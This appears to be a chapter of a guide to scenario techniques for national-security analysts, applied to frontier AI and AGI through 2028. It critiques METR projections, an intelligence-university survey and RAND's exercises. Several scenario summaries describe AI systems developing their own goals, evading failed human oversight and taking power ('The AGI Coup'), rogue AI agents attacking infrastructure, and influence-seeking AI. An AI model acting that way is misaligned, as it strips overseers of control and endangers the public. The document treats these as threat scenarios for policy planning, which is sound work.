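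The fast rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that growth has recently been about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of the computing power that developers buy. Developers could quickly increase the computing power they used for reinforcement learning while its share was small, but once the share is large, that computing power can grow only about as fast as their total spending. A 12-hour time horizon would reach about 400 hours after one year of tenfold growth and one year of 3.3-fold growth, the post's figure for METR's old trend.

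A four-month doubling time is a defensible baseline because it lies between the long-run and recent rates, but the analyst should describe it as a compromise.

The end date matters nearly as much. Extending the projections by eleven months, to the end of 2028, gives task lengths of about 420 hours at the slowest rate, 5,000 at a four-month doubling time and 46,000 at the fastest rate. The highest projection is then 110 times the lowest and equals 23 years of one person's work. No one has a task that long to test an AI on, so a cone that ends in February 2028 is easier to defend, even though it leaves the rest of the year uncovered.

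### Altering the assumptions

A cone built only on task length would leave out most of what a government can influence. The analyst therefore adds pauses in training and chip supply, two drivers that have no trend line. She also restores the automation of AI research, which the scoring exercise in the earlier example had removed from the list.

| Driver | Assumption in the baseline | Altered assumption |
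|---|---|---|
| Growth in task length | Doubles every four months | Doubles every 207 days, or every 89 days |
| Pauses in training | Any pause lasts weeks | All leading developers stop for six months |
| Supply of AI chips | Grows as buyers have planned | A shortage from February 2027 makes each doubling take half as long again |
| Automation of AI research | People still direct most of it | Wild card: AI takes it over in August 2027, and doublings then take one month |

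The length of the pause and the effect of the shortage had to be invented. The analyst has to turn events like these into numbers before she can place them in the cone, and METR's data doesn't show how much a shortage would slow progress. The next table combines the two events with each doubling time. It again contains only arithmetic, and it assumes that the horizon stays constant during a pause.

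| Doubling time | No interruption | Six-month pause | Chip shortage in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 140 hours | 75 hours | 90 hours |
| 4 months | 770 hours | 270 hours | 380 hours |
| 89 days | 3,500 hours | 850 hours | 1,400 hours |

A pause cuts the horizon by a factor of two to four, and a chip shortage cuts it by less. The choice of doubling time changes it by a factor of 11 to 25. Even with a six-month pause, the fastest doubling time gives a horizon of 850 hours, which is longer than the baseline reaches without interruption. Almost all of the cone's width therefore comes from the assumption about doubling time, and debating chip supply would do very little to narrow it.

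The smaller drivers matter more, however, for who controls AI. In the table, every leading developer pauses. If only American companies paused, a foreign developer four months behind them would draw level after four months and be two months ahead when the pause ended. A chip shortage would hurt companies without long-term contracts most and leave AI in the hands of the largest buyers. Both futures have a horizon of a few hundred hours, but a minister would need quite different policies for them, so the analyst writes each one up as a story instead of leaving it as a cell in a table.

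In the wild card scenario, the baseline holds until August 2027, when the horizon is about 270 hours. The horizon then doubles every month for six months, reaching about 17,000 hours. By then it would have stopped being a useful measure, because progress would no longer depend on how quickly people can do research.

Whether this future belongs outside the cone depends on the analyst. Analyst A from the scoring exercise, who expected automation, would put it in the baseline and might treat its failure as the wild card. Analyst B, who did not expect it, would leave it outside, and both would have followed the steps correctly.

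### How the baseline holds the rest in place

The technique is open to anchoring because its steps tell the analyst to fix a baseline and then adjust it. Suppose two analysts each vary the doubling time by one month in either direction, which seems a reasonable margin. One starts from four months, tries three and five, and gets a cone from about 330 to 3,100 hours. The other starts from seven months, tries six and eight, and gets a cone from about 96 to 190 hours. Both analysts explored alternatives, but neither tried a doubling time near the other's baseline, so the cones do not overlap.

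Telling analysts to keep the alternatives "plausible" probably does little to widen the cone. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, reports an experiment with a different scenario method, which asks for plausible futures to encourage people to think beyond the probable ones. Participants interpreted the two words similarly. If analysts building a cone do the same, they will vary each assumption only within the range they already expect.

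An analyst can reduce anchoring by taking the outer assumptions from other people's published estimates, as the example does with 89 and 207 days, instead of adding a margin to her own. A group can have each member write down a doubling time before anyone proposes a baseline. These precautions make sense given how anchoring works, but they bring in only disagreements that somebody has already voiced, so if all the published estimates are wrong in the same direction, the cone will be too.

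### What happened when researchers tried the technique

In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) trained participants in the technique and then gave them a problem unrelated to AI. Participants were asked to imagine that the Turkish government had banned Syrian refugees from entering the country, and to write scenarios that might follow within six months. In a plan presented in 2015, Dhami and Önkal described giving the same problem to final-year undergraduates at Bilkent University in Ankara, who would have 25 minutes of training and 75 minutes for the task. The students could use their own knowledge and a short background text, and would number their scenarios in the order they wrote them.

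The 2022 paper judges the scenarios on five criteria:

- completeness, or whether a scenario covers all the drivers the participant named;
- context, or whether it is relevant to the situation;
- plausibility, or whether the drivers and assumptions lead to the outcome;
- coherence, or whether it is free of contradictions;
- order effects, or whether it follows the consequences of consequences.

The short explanations follow the 2015 plan, which drew its criteria from four people who train defence and security analysts. Two trained raters were to score the scenarios independently, without knowing which technique had produced them.

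On average, participants wrote three scenarios, which Dhami and colleagues could characterise as a baseline, a best case and a worst case. Scenarios were significantly more likely to score high on coherence than on any other criterion. Quality did not depend on which of the three types a scenario was, but scenarios written first were significantly more likely than later ones to score high on the criteria of context and order effects.

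Although the steps call for a wild card, the typical participant seems to have stopped after a middle, a good and a bad future. Sorting futures into good and bad works passably for a refugee crisis, but in the AI example it hides the main driver. Fast progress might be the best case for the company that leads and the worst for a government that has to regulate it, so the 3,500-hour future could be both.

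A perfectly coherent scenario can still be improbable, because each added detail is one more thing that has to happen. The participants were good at coherence, which makes a scenario persuasive, but weaker on completeness, which bears more directly on whether they overlooked something.

If the first scenario gets the best work, an analyst who begins with the baseline will develop the future she already expects more fully than the alternatives. Tiredness or a shortage of time could explain why later scenarios are weaker, but the published result doesn't establish the cause. A team could guard against this imbalance by having different people start with different futures.

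### Simple scenarios and brainstorming

In 2015, Dhami and Önkal planned to assign students to one of three techniques (the cone, simple scenarios or individual brainstorming) and compare how many scenarios each technique produced and how good they were.

In the simple scenarios technique, the analyst lists the relevant forces, chooses a few drivers, and draws a grid with drivers down the side and futures across the top (best case, worst case, baseline and an extra one). She marks each cell with a plus or a minus and writes a story for each column. Individual brainstorming is less structured. Each person writes down every consequence they think of, groups the ideas under headings such as economic and political, and ranks them by importance.

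The grid includes a check that the cone lacks. The analyst must delete or change any driver that does not help to tell the futures apart. In the Brexit example, Dhami and Önkal decided that immigration failed this check. Unfortunately, the remedy was to rename the driver "Effect of low immigration", which assumed that immigration would be low. The analyst could instead have asked what would happen if it rose. Anyone building a cone can still use the check by looking for drivers that never change and asking whether each one's course is certain or whether nobody thought to vary it.

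For AI progress, though, the grid has a serious fault. The time horizon grows in all three projections, so 140, 770 and 3,500 hours would all get a plus, and the driver that accounts for nearly all the uncertainty would appear to make no difference.

The published results don't show which of the three techniques works best. Dhami and colleagues assessed the cone in 2022. Önkal and Dhami (2025), in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, applied much the same criteria to simple scenarios, again with migration as the subject. They examined how quality varied with the type of scenario, the order of writing, the number of drivers and the indicators that participants chose to monitor. They recommend simple scenarios for convenience, because the technique is quick to teach and can be used by individuals or groups. Neither paper compares its technique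 with brainstorming, so neither shows whether people would have done as well without it.

The studies also rated the quality of scenarios, not their accuracy. Participants imagined a ban and described what would follow, so there was no outcome to compare their scenarios with. The criteria came from people who teach analysts, so a high score shows that a student produced what trainers look for. It doesn't show that her expectations were accurate or that the technique changed them. The 2015 plan included a measure closer to that, a rating of how much each participant's scenarios differed from one another, but it is not among the five criteria in the 2022 paper. Researchers have run experiments that score accuracy for other structured techniques. For the cone, the nearest thing to a test would be to give several teams the 12-hour starting point, record each member's own estimate for February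 2028, and check the teams' cones against METR's figures when the date arrives, provided that METR can still measure tasks that long.

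## Building a set of alternative futures for AGI

In alternative futures analysis, the analyst gives every future the same attention. There is no expected course for the futures to stay close to, as there is in the cone of plausibility. The CIA's primer recommends the technique when a situation is too complex, or its outcome too uncertain, for analysts to trust a single forecast. A team can do the analysis in a few hours or hold a workshop of several days with outside experts and a trained facilitator.

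### The steps, applied to frontier AI in 2028

Analysts first interview experts and officials to settle the focal issue, the question that all the futures must address. They then bring together specialists from inside and outside the agency to brainstorm about the forces that could affect it. The group agrees on the two most important and most uncertain forces and turns each into an axis with a named state at either end, such as fast and slow economic growth. Crossing the axes makes a grid of four futures. For each future, the group writes a vivid story of how the world got there and lists signposts, observable events that would show that the world is moving toward that future.

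The focal issue can be the running question about frontier AI in 2028. The earlier scoring exercise ranked computing power and government control as the top drivers. An analyst who noticed that it ranked the automation of AI research low could still use that driver as one axis, with the spread of models and methods across borders as the other. Each axis needs a threshold. For example, research could count as automated when AI does most of it at one or more leading developers, and spread could count as fast when foreign developers match each leading model within three months.

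| | Models and methods spread slowly | Models and methods spread fast |
|---|---|---|
| **People still direct most AI research** | *Steady lead.* A few American companies stay well ahead, and Washington can govern frontier AI by regulating them. Signpost: foreign developers take longer to match each new American model. | *Common property.* Many developers have similar models, and no government can restrict them alone. Signpost: a model that anyone can download matches the leaders within three months. |
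| **AI does most AI research** | *Runaway leader.* One developer's lead grows from months to years. Signpost: a developer stops releasing its best models but keeps buying chips. | *Crowded race.* Developers in rival countries speed up together, and none dares to slow down. Signpost: developers in two countries report that AI did most of the research behind their latest models. |

In one possible story for *Runaway leader*, an American company finds in the summer of 2027 that its models can plan and run experiments with little supervision. It keeps the best model for its own use and stops publishing its methods, so foreign developers have nothing to copy. By early 2028 it is more than a year ahead, and the White House learns this from an employee who has resigned. Washington spends the rest of the year negotiating with a company that it cannot replace or risk shutting down.

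This scenario is invented, but it has to explain why automation and slow spread would occur together. Here the explanation is secrecy, and an official who finds that implausible knows which part to dispute.

### What two axes leave out

The grid's main weakness is that it leaves out computing power, government control and investment, three of the five drivers listed earlier. If each driver has two possible states, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so each quarter of the grid covers eight. Whoever writes the story for a quarter picks one of the eight, often without noticing. *Runaway leader* assumes plentiful chips and a government that pays no attention until it is too late. If Washington had required a licence for large training runs in 2026, that quarter would need a different story.

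The choice of axes also matters more than anything the group does afterwards. Five drivers allow ten pairs of axes, and twenty allow 190. Analysts A and B disagree about the automation of AI research. If the group had crossed the two top-scoring drivers, A and B could have written stories under the same four headings while imagining very different worlds.

The primer asks the group to choose the two drivers by consensus, which can lose a contested driver just as scoring can.

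### Fourteen dimensions instead of two

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), of the US intelligence agencies' National Intelligence University, tried to keep far more drivers. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* uses morphological analysis, which lists the possible states of many drivers and keeps only the consistent combinations. The paper calls the drivers dimensions and the states conditions.

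Six of their 14 dimensions concern the technology, including how capable AI becomes, how abruptly it changes, how widely it spreads and when it arrives. Three more cover competition between countries and companies, the main type of risk, and the main technical safety problem. The other five concern control: who develops advanced AI, in which region, under what international and corporate rules, and with what safety techniques.

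Small groups of experts usually do this kind of analysis in meetings. Kilian and colleagues thought AI's future was too contested for that, so they ran a survey. They approached university research groups, safety teams at AI companies, machine-learning researchers, and risk analysts in defence and intelligence, and also recruited through online forums and conferences. Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. The researchers received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which respondents found harder to judge. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for five of the dimensions.

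| Dimension | Conditions (impact, likelihood) |
|---|---|
| Transition to advanced AI | Slow (0.20, 0.33); moderate and uncontrolled (0.60, 0.55); moderate and competitive (0.50, 0.55); fast (0.88, 0.45) |
| Spread | Decentralised (0.40, 0.49); several leading companies in several countries (0.56, 0.66); centralised (0.75, 0.38) |
| Arrival | Under 20 years (0.78, 0.42); 20–40 years (0.59, 0.66); over 40 years (0.34, 0.43) |
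| Competition | Cooperation (0.13, 0.37); isolation (0.60, 0.49); company monopolies (0.71, 0.63); arms race (0.86, 0.67) |
| Region that gets there first | US and Western Europe (0.20, 0.78); Asia-Pacific (0.66, 0.54); elsewhere (0.53, 0.27) |

A fast transition had the highest impact rating of any condition, followed by an arms race and AI systems that seek influence (0.84). Respondents thought it most likely that the United States or Western Europe would develop advanced AI first. They also thought it likely that system failures would be the main risk and that the main technical problem would be making AI's goals match people's (0.74 each).

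### Counting the combinations

Kilian and colleagues report 47 conditions and 15,116,544 possible combinations, but these numbers are inconsistent. Their calculation uses four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations but only 16 + 30 = 46 conditions. The appendix also defines 46 conditions in the 14 dimensions, and the results contain ratings for 46. The appendix adds three superintelligence scenarios outside those dimensions, for a total of 49. A 47th condition within the dimensions would have raised the number of combinations to about 19 or 20 million, depending on its dimension.

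The slip does no harm by itself, and the number of pairs of conditions matters more. Nobody can read 15 million futures, but an analyst can check conditions two at a time and rule out every future that contains a contradictory pair. The 14 dimensions form 91 pairs, which together contain 981 pairs of conditions to check.

Each check can eliminate many futures. For example, "low" capability means that AI stays roughly as capable as it was at the time of the survey, while a "fast" transition means that AI goes from human level to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, within minutes, hours or days. These cannot both happen. Each comes from a dimension with four conditions, so excluding the pair removes one combination in 16, or 944,784 futures.

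The researchers probably excluded few inconsistent pairs. They report that 1,120 pairs remained after they removed duplicates and inconsistent pairs, but the 14 dimensions allow only 981. The most likely explanation is that they treated the three superintelligence scenarios as a fifteenth dimension, which would give 1,119 pairs, one fewer than they report. If so, they removed almost nothing except pairs within the same dimension, and kept contradictions such as low capability with a fast transition. Their example of an inconsistent pair, a condition matched with itself, supports this reading.

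The list of conditions also depended on who wrote it. *Definitions for Conditions*, an unsigned document that looks like another version of the survey's definitions, has the same 14 dimensions in nearly the same wording. It has 45 conditions because it mentions a fast transition under human-level AI instead of listing it separately. The published study lists a fast transition separately, and that condition received the highest impact rating, a result that could not have appeared if the survey had used the other list.

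### From ratings to four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues scored each pair by averaging the ratings of its two conditions. For example, human-level AI has a likelihood rating of 0.51 and a moderate, competitive transition has 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53.

This would be a mistake if the ratings were probabilities, but they aren't. Two things can't happen together more often than the less likely of them happens alone, so the pair's probability could not exceed 0.51, and it would be 0.28 if the two were independent. But respondents were told to judge each condition separately. Their likelihoods for the three arrival dates add up to 1.51, although AI can arrive only once, and those for the four types of competition add up to 2.16. Kilian and colleagues still describe the ratings as percentages and sometimes as probabilities, so a reader could easily take 0.53 to mean slightly better than even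 odds.

Averaging also gives moderate scores to impossible combinations. For example, low capability with a fast transition would get an impact of 0.65 and a likelihood of 0.36.

The researchers then used a clustering algorithm, k-means, to sort the pairs into groups. The user chooses the number of groups, which here was four. The algorithm places four centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers assigned each condition to one of the groups and wrote a scenario for each group.

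| Scenario | What happens | Advanced AI arrives | The researchers' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, big companies lose their dominance, and networks of scientists look for new methods | After 2062 | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | Rival blocs compete, technology companies gain power over states, and institutions can't keep up | 2042–2062 | One of the more plausible futures |
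| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many modest AI systems become highly capable by interacting with one another | 2042–2062 | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Emergence | A secret, centralised programme in a non-Western state makes a sudden breakthrough during an arms race | Before 2042 | Somewhat unlikely, very high impact |

The procedure groups pairs because their scores are similar, not because one condition makes another more likely. This probably explains why the breakthrough in *Accelerating Change* comes from embodiment, meaning that AI learns through a real or simulated body. The researchers present this result as a strength and remark that scenarios of this type rarely include embodiment. But embodiment scored 0.47 for impact and 0.54 for likelihood, and the competitive transition in the same scenario scored 0.50 and 0.55, so the program would have put them close together whether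 or not they are related. An unfamiliar combination can still be worth analyzing, but readers should look for a mechanism that connects its parts.

*Emergence* has a simpler origin, since anyone could have produced it by picking the most alarming answer to each question. Its fast transition, centralised development, arrival within 20 years, arms race, influence-seeking AI and Asia-Pacific location each had the highest impact rating in their dimension. So did its other two technical assumptions, that present methods are enough and that a new algorithm suddenly makes far better use of existing computers. Respondents rated the impact of advanced AI at 0.20 if it came first from the United States or Western Europe and at 0.66 if it came from the Asia-Pacific region. They may have had good reasons, but the scenario's non-Western villain comes from their opinions, and no later step in the procedure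 tests those opinions.

The study also calculated correlations between the ratings and found two groups of related conditions. One contained a fast transition, an arms race, weak governance and early arrival. The other contained international cooperation, strong governance and late arrival. Kilian and colleagues interpret these links as signs that a change in one condition could influence another. The correlations can equally show that respondents assume good conditions go together and bad conditions go together. An analyst would have to study arms races themselves to learn whether one would weaken governance.

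### What an average of expert opinion adds

Averaging can improve an estimate when people make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 and are 0.15 too high on average because everyone in the group has read the same books. Averaging 79 answers reduces the random error to 0.25/√79, or about 0.03, so the result would look precise, but it would still be about 0.15 too high.

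The study can't show how large any shared error was. Respondents who reported only basic knowledge gave widely scattered ratings, while those with intermediate or expert knowledge stayed closer to the average. The researchers attribute this to experience, which they think makes judgement more moderate. But specialists who go to the same conferences would agree with one another even if they were all mistaken. The average also hides disagreement. The average of 0.45 for a fast transition could mean that everyone was undecided, or that half the respondents thought it very likely and half dismissed it. An official would want to know which, since only the second case points to a dispute that evidence might settle.

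On the other hand, the survey's results surprised its designers. Respondents rated influence-seeking AI much more likely (0.65) than the designers had expected, and a fast transition less likely. The designers also hadn't expected so much support for advanced AI emerging from many interacting systems, which got 0.66, the highest likelihood in its dimension. These surprises show that the survey recorded the respondents' priors, not just the designers' own assumptions, which is useful to an analyst who doesn't know what specialists believe. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had published their own ratings from before the survey.

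These opinions date from 2022, when the newest milestones the researchers could cite were Google's language model PaLM, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. The main assumption of the *Balancing Act* scenario is that AI stays about as capable as it was then. That assumption no longer holds, because by 2026 leading models could complete software tasks that take a person half a day or more.

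The arrival dates are less obviously out of date, partly because their definitions overlap. "Less than 20 years" means before 2040, and "20 to 40 years" means between 2035 and 2070, so a respondent who expected advanced AI in 2037 could have chosen either.

### RAND's eight scenarios

In their RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) kept two axes but changed what one of them measures. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can, and assume that it is possible and will transform the world.

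They reviewed the literature and drafted scenarios, choosing those with the greatest potential impact over the most probable. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's remark, from his foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. They then interviewed 26 people, mainly AI researchers and geopolitics specialists, and revised the scenarios in response.

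One axis is whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely. The other is the outcome for the United States and its rivals.

| | Empowers the United States | Empowers US adversaries | Weakens both | AGI is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

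In the CIA's version, both axes are drivers, and the analyst works out what follows from them. Pavel and colleagues start with an outcome and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. Every scenario therefore comes with a list of its assumptions, which makes them unusually easy to see.

For example, *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads* requires the United States to stay ahead in research and in attracting talent, companies to make money from AGI, allies to cooperate on restricting chips, and developers to make AGI reliable. It also requires technical leadership to bring a lasting advantage, which Pavel and colleagues say is unclear because a country that follows quickly might gain just as much. *The AGI Coup*, in which AI systems take power from governments, assumes that the systems develop their own goals, that human oversight fails, and that the systems can cooperate on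 a scale no experiment has shown.

The interviews seem to have changed the framework. Interviewees regularly named centralisation as important. They also resisted dividing the outcomes into the United States winning or losing, and the published axis has four outcomes instead of two. This is evidence that consulting outsiders can correct analysts' first idea of a problem. But the report doesn't include the first drafts, so a reader can't tell how much else the interviews changed. The interviewees were also responding to existing scenarios, which could have anchored their answers. Four of the seven authors had already contributed to a RAND paper, *AI and Geopolitics* (2023), which argued that nations could rise or fall depending on how they managed AI.

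The outcome axis is defined from an American point of view. In *Cold War 2*, the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI, and the scenario appears under "empowers US adversaries" because the United States loses its present advantage. Pavel and colleagues considered a separate outcome in which both countries gain in proportion, but included it in the first two columns because they judged that such gains usually favour one side. Analysts in India or Brazil would need different columns, since none of the eight scenarios depends on whether their countries gain or lose.

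The set also has no future in which progress towards AGI levels off. In the last column, AGI development stops because the actors consider it too dangerous or because of a war. The omission follows from the opening assumption that AGI is possible. A government that relied on these scenarios alone would have no plan for AI that turns out to be useful but ordinary.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that the scenarios are neither predictions nor a complete set, and that their assumptions may prove false. They interviewed mainly AI experts, which they say may have given technical factors too much weight and carried any blind spots the experts had into the scenarios. They also note that the axes are not independent. If training becomes cheap, for instance, more actors can build AGI and it becomes harder for the United States to dominate. Some cells of the grid are therefore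 much easier to reach than others, although the table gives them equal space.

### Three yes-or-no questions

A grid of eight futures can also come from three questions with two answers each, as in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote the essay (Observatorio Global UDLAP, 2026). *Foreign Affairs* published it on 27 January 2026 (ThinkTankWeekly, 2026), and the Turkish site Kritik Bakis carried it in February.

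Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or reach limits and stay uneven, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems. They want to expose the assumptions behind American policy. For example, someone who wants to spend everything on frontier AI assumes that breakthroughs are hard to copy, while someone who wants to sell American systems abroad before China sells its own often assumes they are easy to copy.

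Two answers to each of the three questions give eight worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman discuss what Washington should do in each. Superintelligence is possible in four of them. If copying is hard and China is racing, the United States might have to consider a second Manhattan Project. If copying is hard and China is not racing, the United States leads alone and has to work out how to use its lead without alarming everyone else. If copying is easy and China is racing, powerful systems spread quickly and the priority becomes defending against attacks that use them. If copying is easy and China is not racing, the United States leads alone only briefly. The other four worlds have no superintelligence and lower stakes, and one of them is a long contest in research and industry.

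Unlike RAND's design, this one has AI progress reach a limit in half of its worlds. It also includes worlds in which China isn't racing, although Sullivan and Feldman note that many people are sure it is. The essay does well on the test of whether a set includes futures that analysts had left out.

However, the two authors chose the questions themselves, and the essay describes no survey or interviews behind the choice. They concede that each question could have a range of answers and that more questions could be added. Each added question doubles the number of worlds, so asking whether people can keep control of the most capable systems would give 16. In the essay, loss of control is a danger within several of the worlds, whereas in RAND's *AGI Coup* it decides the outcome.

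Yes-or-no answers can also hide the detail that a decision depends on. In the world where superintelligence is easy to copy and China races, Sullivan and Feldman say the value of export controls on chips depends on why copying is easy. The controls are essentially useless if China has built its own alternative to American chips and the systems around them, but they can still buy time if China copies or steals models.

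The answers are also not independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would probably start racing "overnight". The world in which the United States stands alone would then become the arms race. A set of futures can treat such a world as a stage leading to another, but the grid treats all the worlds equally.

Sullivan and Feldman name several priorities that they expect to hold in most of the worlds, including computing power, advanced manufacturing, basic research and cooperation with allies. Identifying such priorities is one of the best uses of alternative futures, because officials can act on them without knowing which future will come. But the eight worlds depend on the questions Sullivan and Feldman chose, and a policy that suits most of them might fail in a world those questions leave out.

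### When different teams choose the same axis

All these frameworks include the concentration of AI development. It is one of RAND's two axes and one of the 14 dimensions in the intelligence university's study, and in the essay it depends on how easily rivals can copy breakthroughs. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, placed its five scenarios on axes of concentration and speed.

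The teams' agreement could mean that concentration matters most, or that they read the same writers. Kilian and colleagues discuss accounts by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky of a sudden takeover by one system. Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and its predecessors. If the teams started from the same views, their agreement is weak evidence, as it was when intelligence agencies agreed about Iraq.

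A sponsor could spend a few days testing whether the choice of axes depends on the group's background. The sponsor would give the same focal issue to a second group, such as economic historians or engineers from the chip industry, and ask them to choose their axes before they read any published scenarios. If they also chose concentration, that would be some evidence that the choice didn't just reflect the AI specialists' background. If they chose electricity supply or public opinion, the sponsor would have found a driver that the AI specialists had missed.

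## Starting from the event: what-if and high-impact/low-probability analysis

A team that builds its futures from two axes can miss an important event because nobody thought of it or because everyone thought it too unlikely to deserve an axis. What-if analysis and high-impact/low-probability analysis avoid this by starting with the event. The CIA's primer treats the two techniques as closely related, and both produce paths to the event and signs to watch for. In high-impact/low-probability analysis, the analyst first argues that the consequences would be grave enough to deserve attention even though the event is unlikely, then maps the ways it could happen. In what-if analysis, she takes the event's importance for granted, supposes that it has happened, and explains how.

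The better choice depends on what the reader doubts. What-if analysis suits an official who accepts that the event would be a disaster but thinks it can't happen, while high-impact/low-probability analysis suits one who has never considered what the event would mean.

### What-if analysis step by step

NATO (2017) gives six steps for what-if analysis in a handbook for its staff officers and rates the technique as hard. It recommends the technique for challenging a confident forecast that may not be justified. One such forecast is that American companies will keep their lead in AI through 2028.

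The analyst first defines the event in one sentence: "In October 2028, a Chinese developer has the world's most capable AI system." She and her colleagues then brainstorm incidents that could have helped cause it. They might list an accident that halts training in the United States, the theft of an American model's files, and a Chinese chip factory that starts producing in volume.

Most of the work is in the next step, when she links the incidents into one or more paths and traces each one backward, asking what must have happened just before. To lead in October 2028, the Chinese developer must have overtaken rivals who had stopped or slowed down. They might have stopped because Washington ordered a six-month halt to training that spring, after an accident. Washington might have acted without waiting for an agreement with Beijing because voters were frightened. The Chinese developer must already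 have been less than six months behind for the halt to reverse the lead. From this last condition, the team learns that a one-sided halt is much riskier when the gap is small, without having to estimate how likely the accident was.

In the remaining steps, the analyst supports each link with evidence, considers the consequences, lists signposts and checks them regularly. Signposts for this path include a bill in Congress to halt training without a matching agreement abroad, and test results showing a gap of less than six months.

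According to NATO, one benefit of the technique is that participants stop arguing about an event's probability and think about its causes. One drawback it lists is that the technique tries to predict the future, which makes the results very uncertain. These two points are in tension. An analyst who says only "if this happened, it probably happened this way" has not predicted the event. The statement becomes a prediction when she or a reader forgets the "if", which is easy after several hours spent on the story.

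The same handbook also covers the pre-mortem, a related technique in which planners imagine that their own plan has failed and write down the cause, anonymously if they wish. In the handbook's example, several planners wrote that they would have too few forces if two enemies attacked at once, and the team added this to its list of things to fix. The exercise gave them no new facts. Some of them probably had the doubt already and found it easier to mention when they only had to suppose the plan had failed, not predict that it would.

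### The premises of RAND's exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises also begin with a crisis that has already happened. Participants play senior officials who must advise the president. Rich Girven, who co-wrote RAND's review of structured techniques, writes that the aim is preparedness, not prediction. He reports that his team has run 52 of these sessions using nine scenarios. The sessions last two hours each and total more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per session.

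*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American AI company asks for government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

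Participants concluded that the government must be able to understand frontier AI at home and abroad and needs a framework for working with the companies. They often advocated capital investment and looser energy rules, and identified opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Much of this follows from how RAND wrote the premise. Participants received an unconfirmed report and an unconfirmed claim, so they had to ask whether each was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check. If the scenario had opened with an AGI that government scientists had already verified, participants would have talked much less about checking. The premise also centered on a sum of money, which encouraged discussion of money. If Chinese researchers had instead found a cheap new training method, participants might have talked more about secrecy and less about power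 stations.

Small changes in the wording of the premise could also matter. Girven describes it as an announcement by China, but in the after-action report participants learn of the decision through intelligence. An announcement could be a bluff aimed at Washington. A secret decision is less likely to be a bluff, but the intelligence about it could be wrong.

The participants' own views accounted for most of the remaining differences. People who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. People who put safety first would give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Estimates of how much time the government had depended on what each person meant by AGI. People with different starting views gave different advice from the same premise, which supports the claim that the techniques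 formalise priors. But the discussion also showed that much of the disagreement was about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and participants wanted the government to be able to assess that quickly.

In the other published scenario, Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack across the world. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of it in *Infinite Potential*, a companion report with the same main title. Participants disagreed about who was responsible, and they wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. They therefore made rapid attribution a priority, along with tougher infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

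Many participants also thought that present capabilities were inadequate. They said that if a rogue AI had caused the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far. But RAND wrote the extent of the spread into the scenario, so an official who cites this conclusion as a finding about AI is citing RAND's own assumption. The demand for attribution is a sounder result because it doesn't depend on the size of the attack.

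RAND could measure the effect of its premises with little extra work, since its 52 sessions on nine scenarios average nearly six each. It could tell half the groups that China plans to reach AGI in 12 months and the other half 36 months. If the 36-month groups gave much the same advice, the urgency came from the participants, but if they were far calmer, it came from the deadline.

In what-if analysis, the analyst supposes that an event has happened and must then explain how it came about. In the exercises, participants mostly looked forward, from the crisis to the response. Working backward from the first premise of Two Moonshots, an analyst would ask why Beijing thought $200 billion would be enough. Perhaps a Chinese laboratory had shown the leadership a result that made money look like the main obstacle. Twelve months leaves little time to build data centres, so the programme would probably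 have to take over computers that Chinese companies already owned. Leading researchers might stop publishing. A government could watch for all of these signs now.

### High-impact/low-probability analysis step by step

In the CIA's primer, the analyst first defines the outcome clearly, so that readers see why they should spend time on something they consider very unlikely. She then works out one or more paths to it, as precisely as she can. To each path she adds possible triggers, sudden events that could start or speed it up, such as an economic shock or a leader's illness. The primer suggests brainstorming these with people of varied experience. For each path she also lists signs that events are following it. Finally, she identifies whatever could prevent the outcome or make it less harmful.

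Suppose most analysts think it very unlikely that anyone will steal the files of a leading American model and publish them before the end of 2028. The analyst assumes it happens and starts with the consequences. Anyone with enough computers could run the model, and skilled users could remove its safety restrictions. No government could recall the copies. American companies would lose, in a day, a lead they had built up over months, at least for that model.

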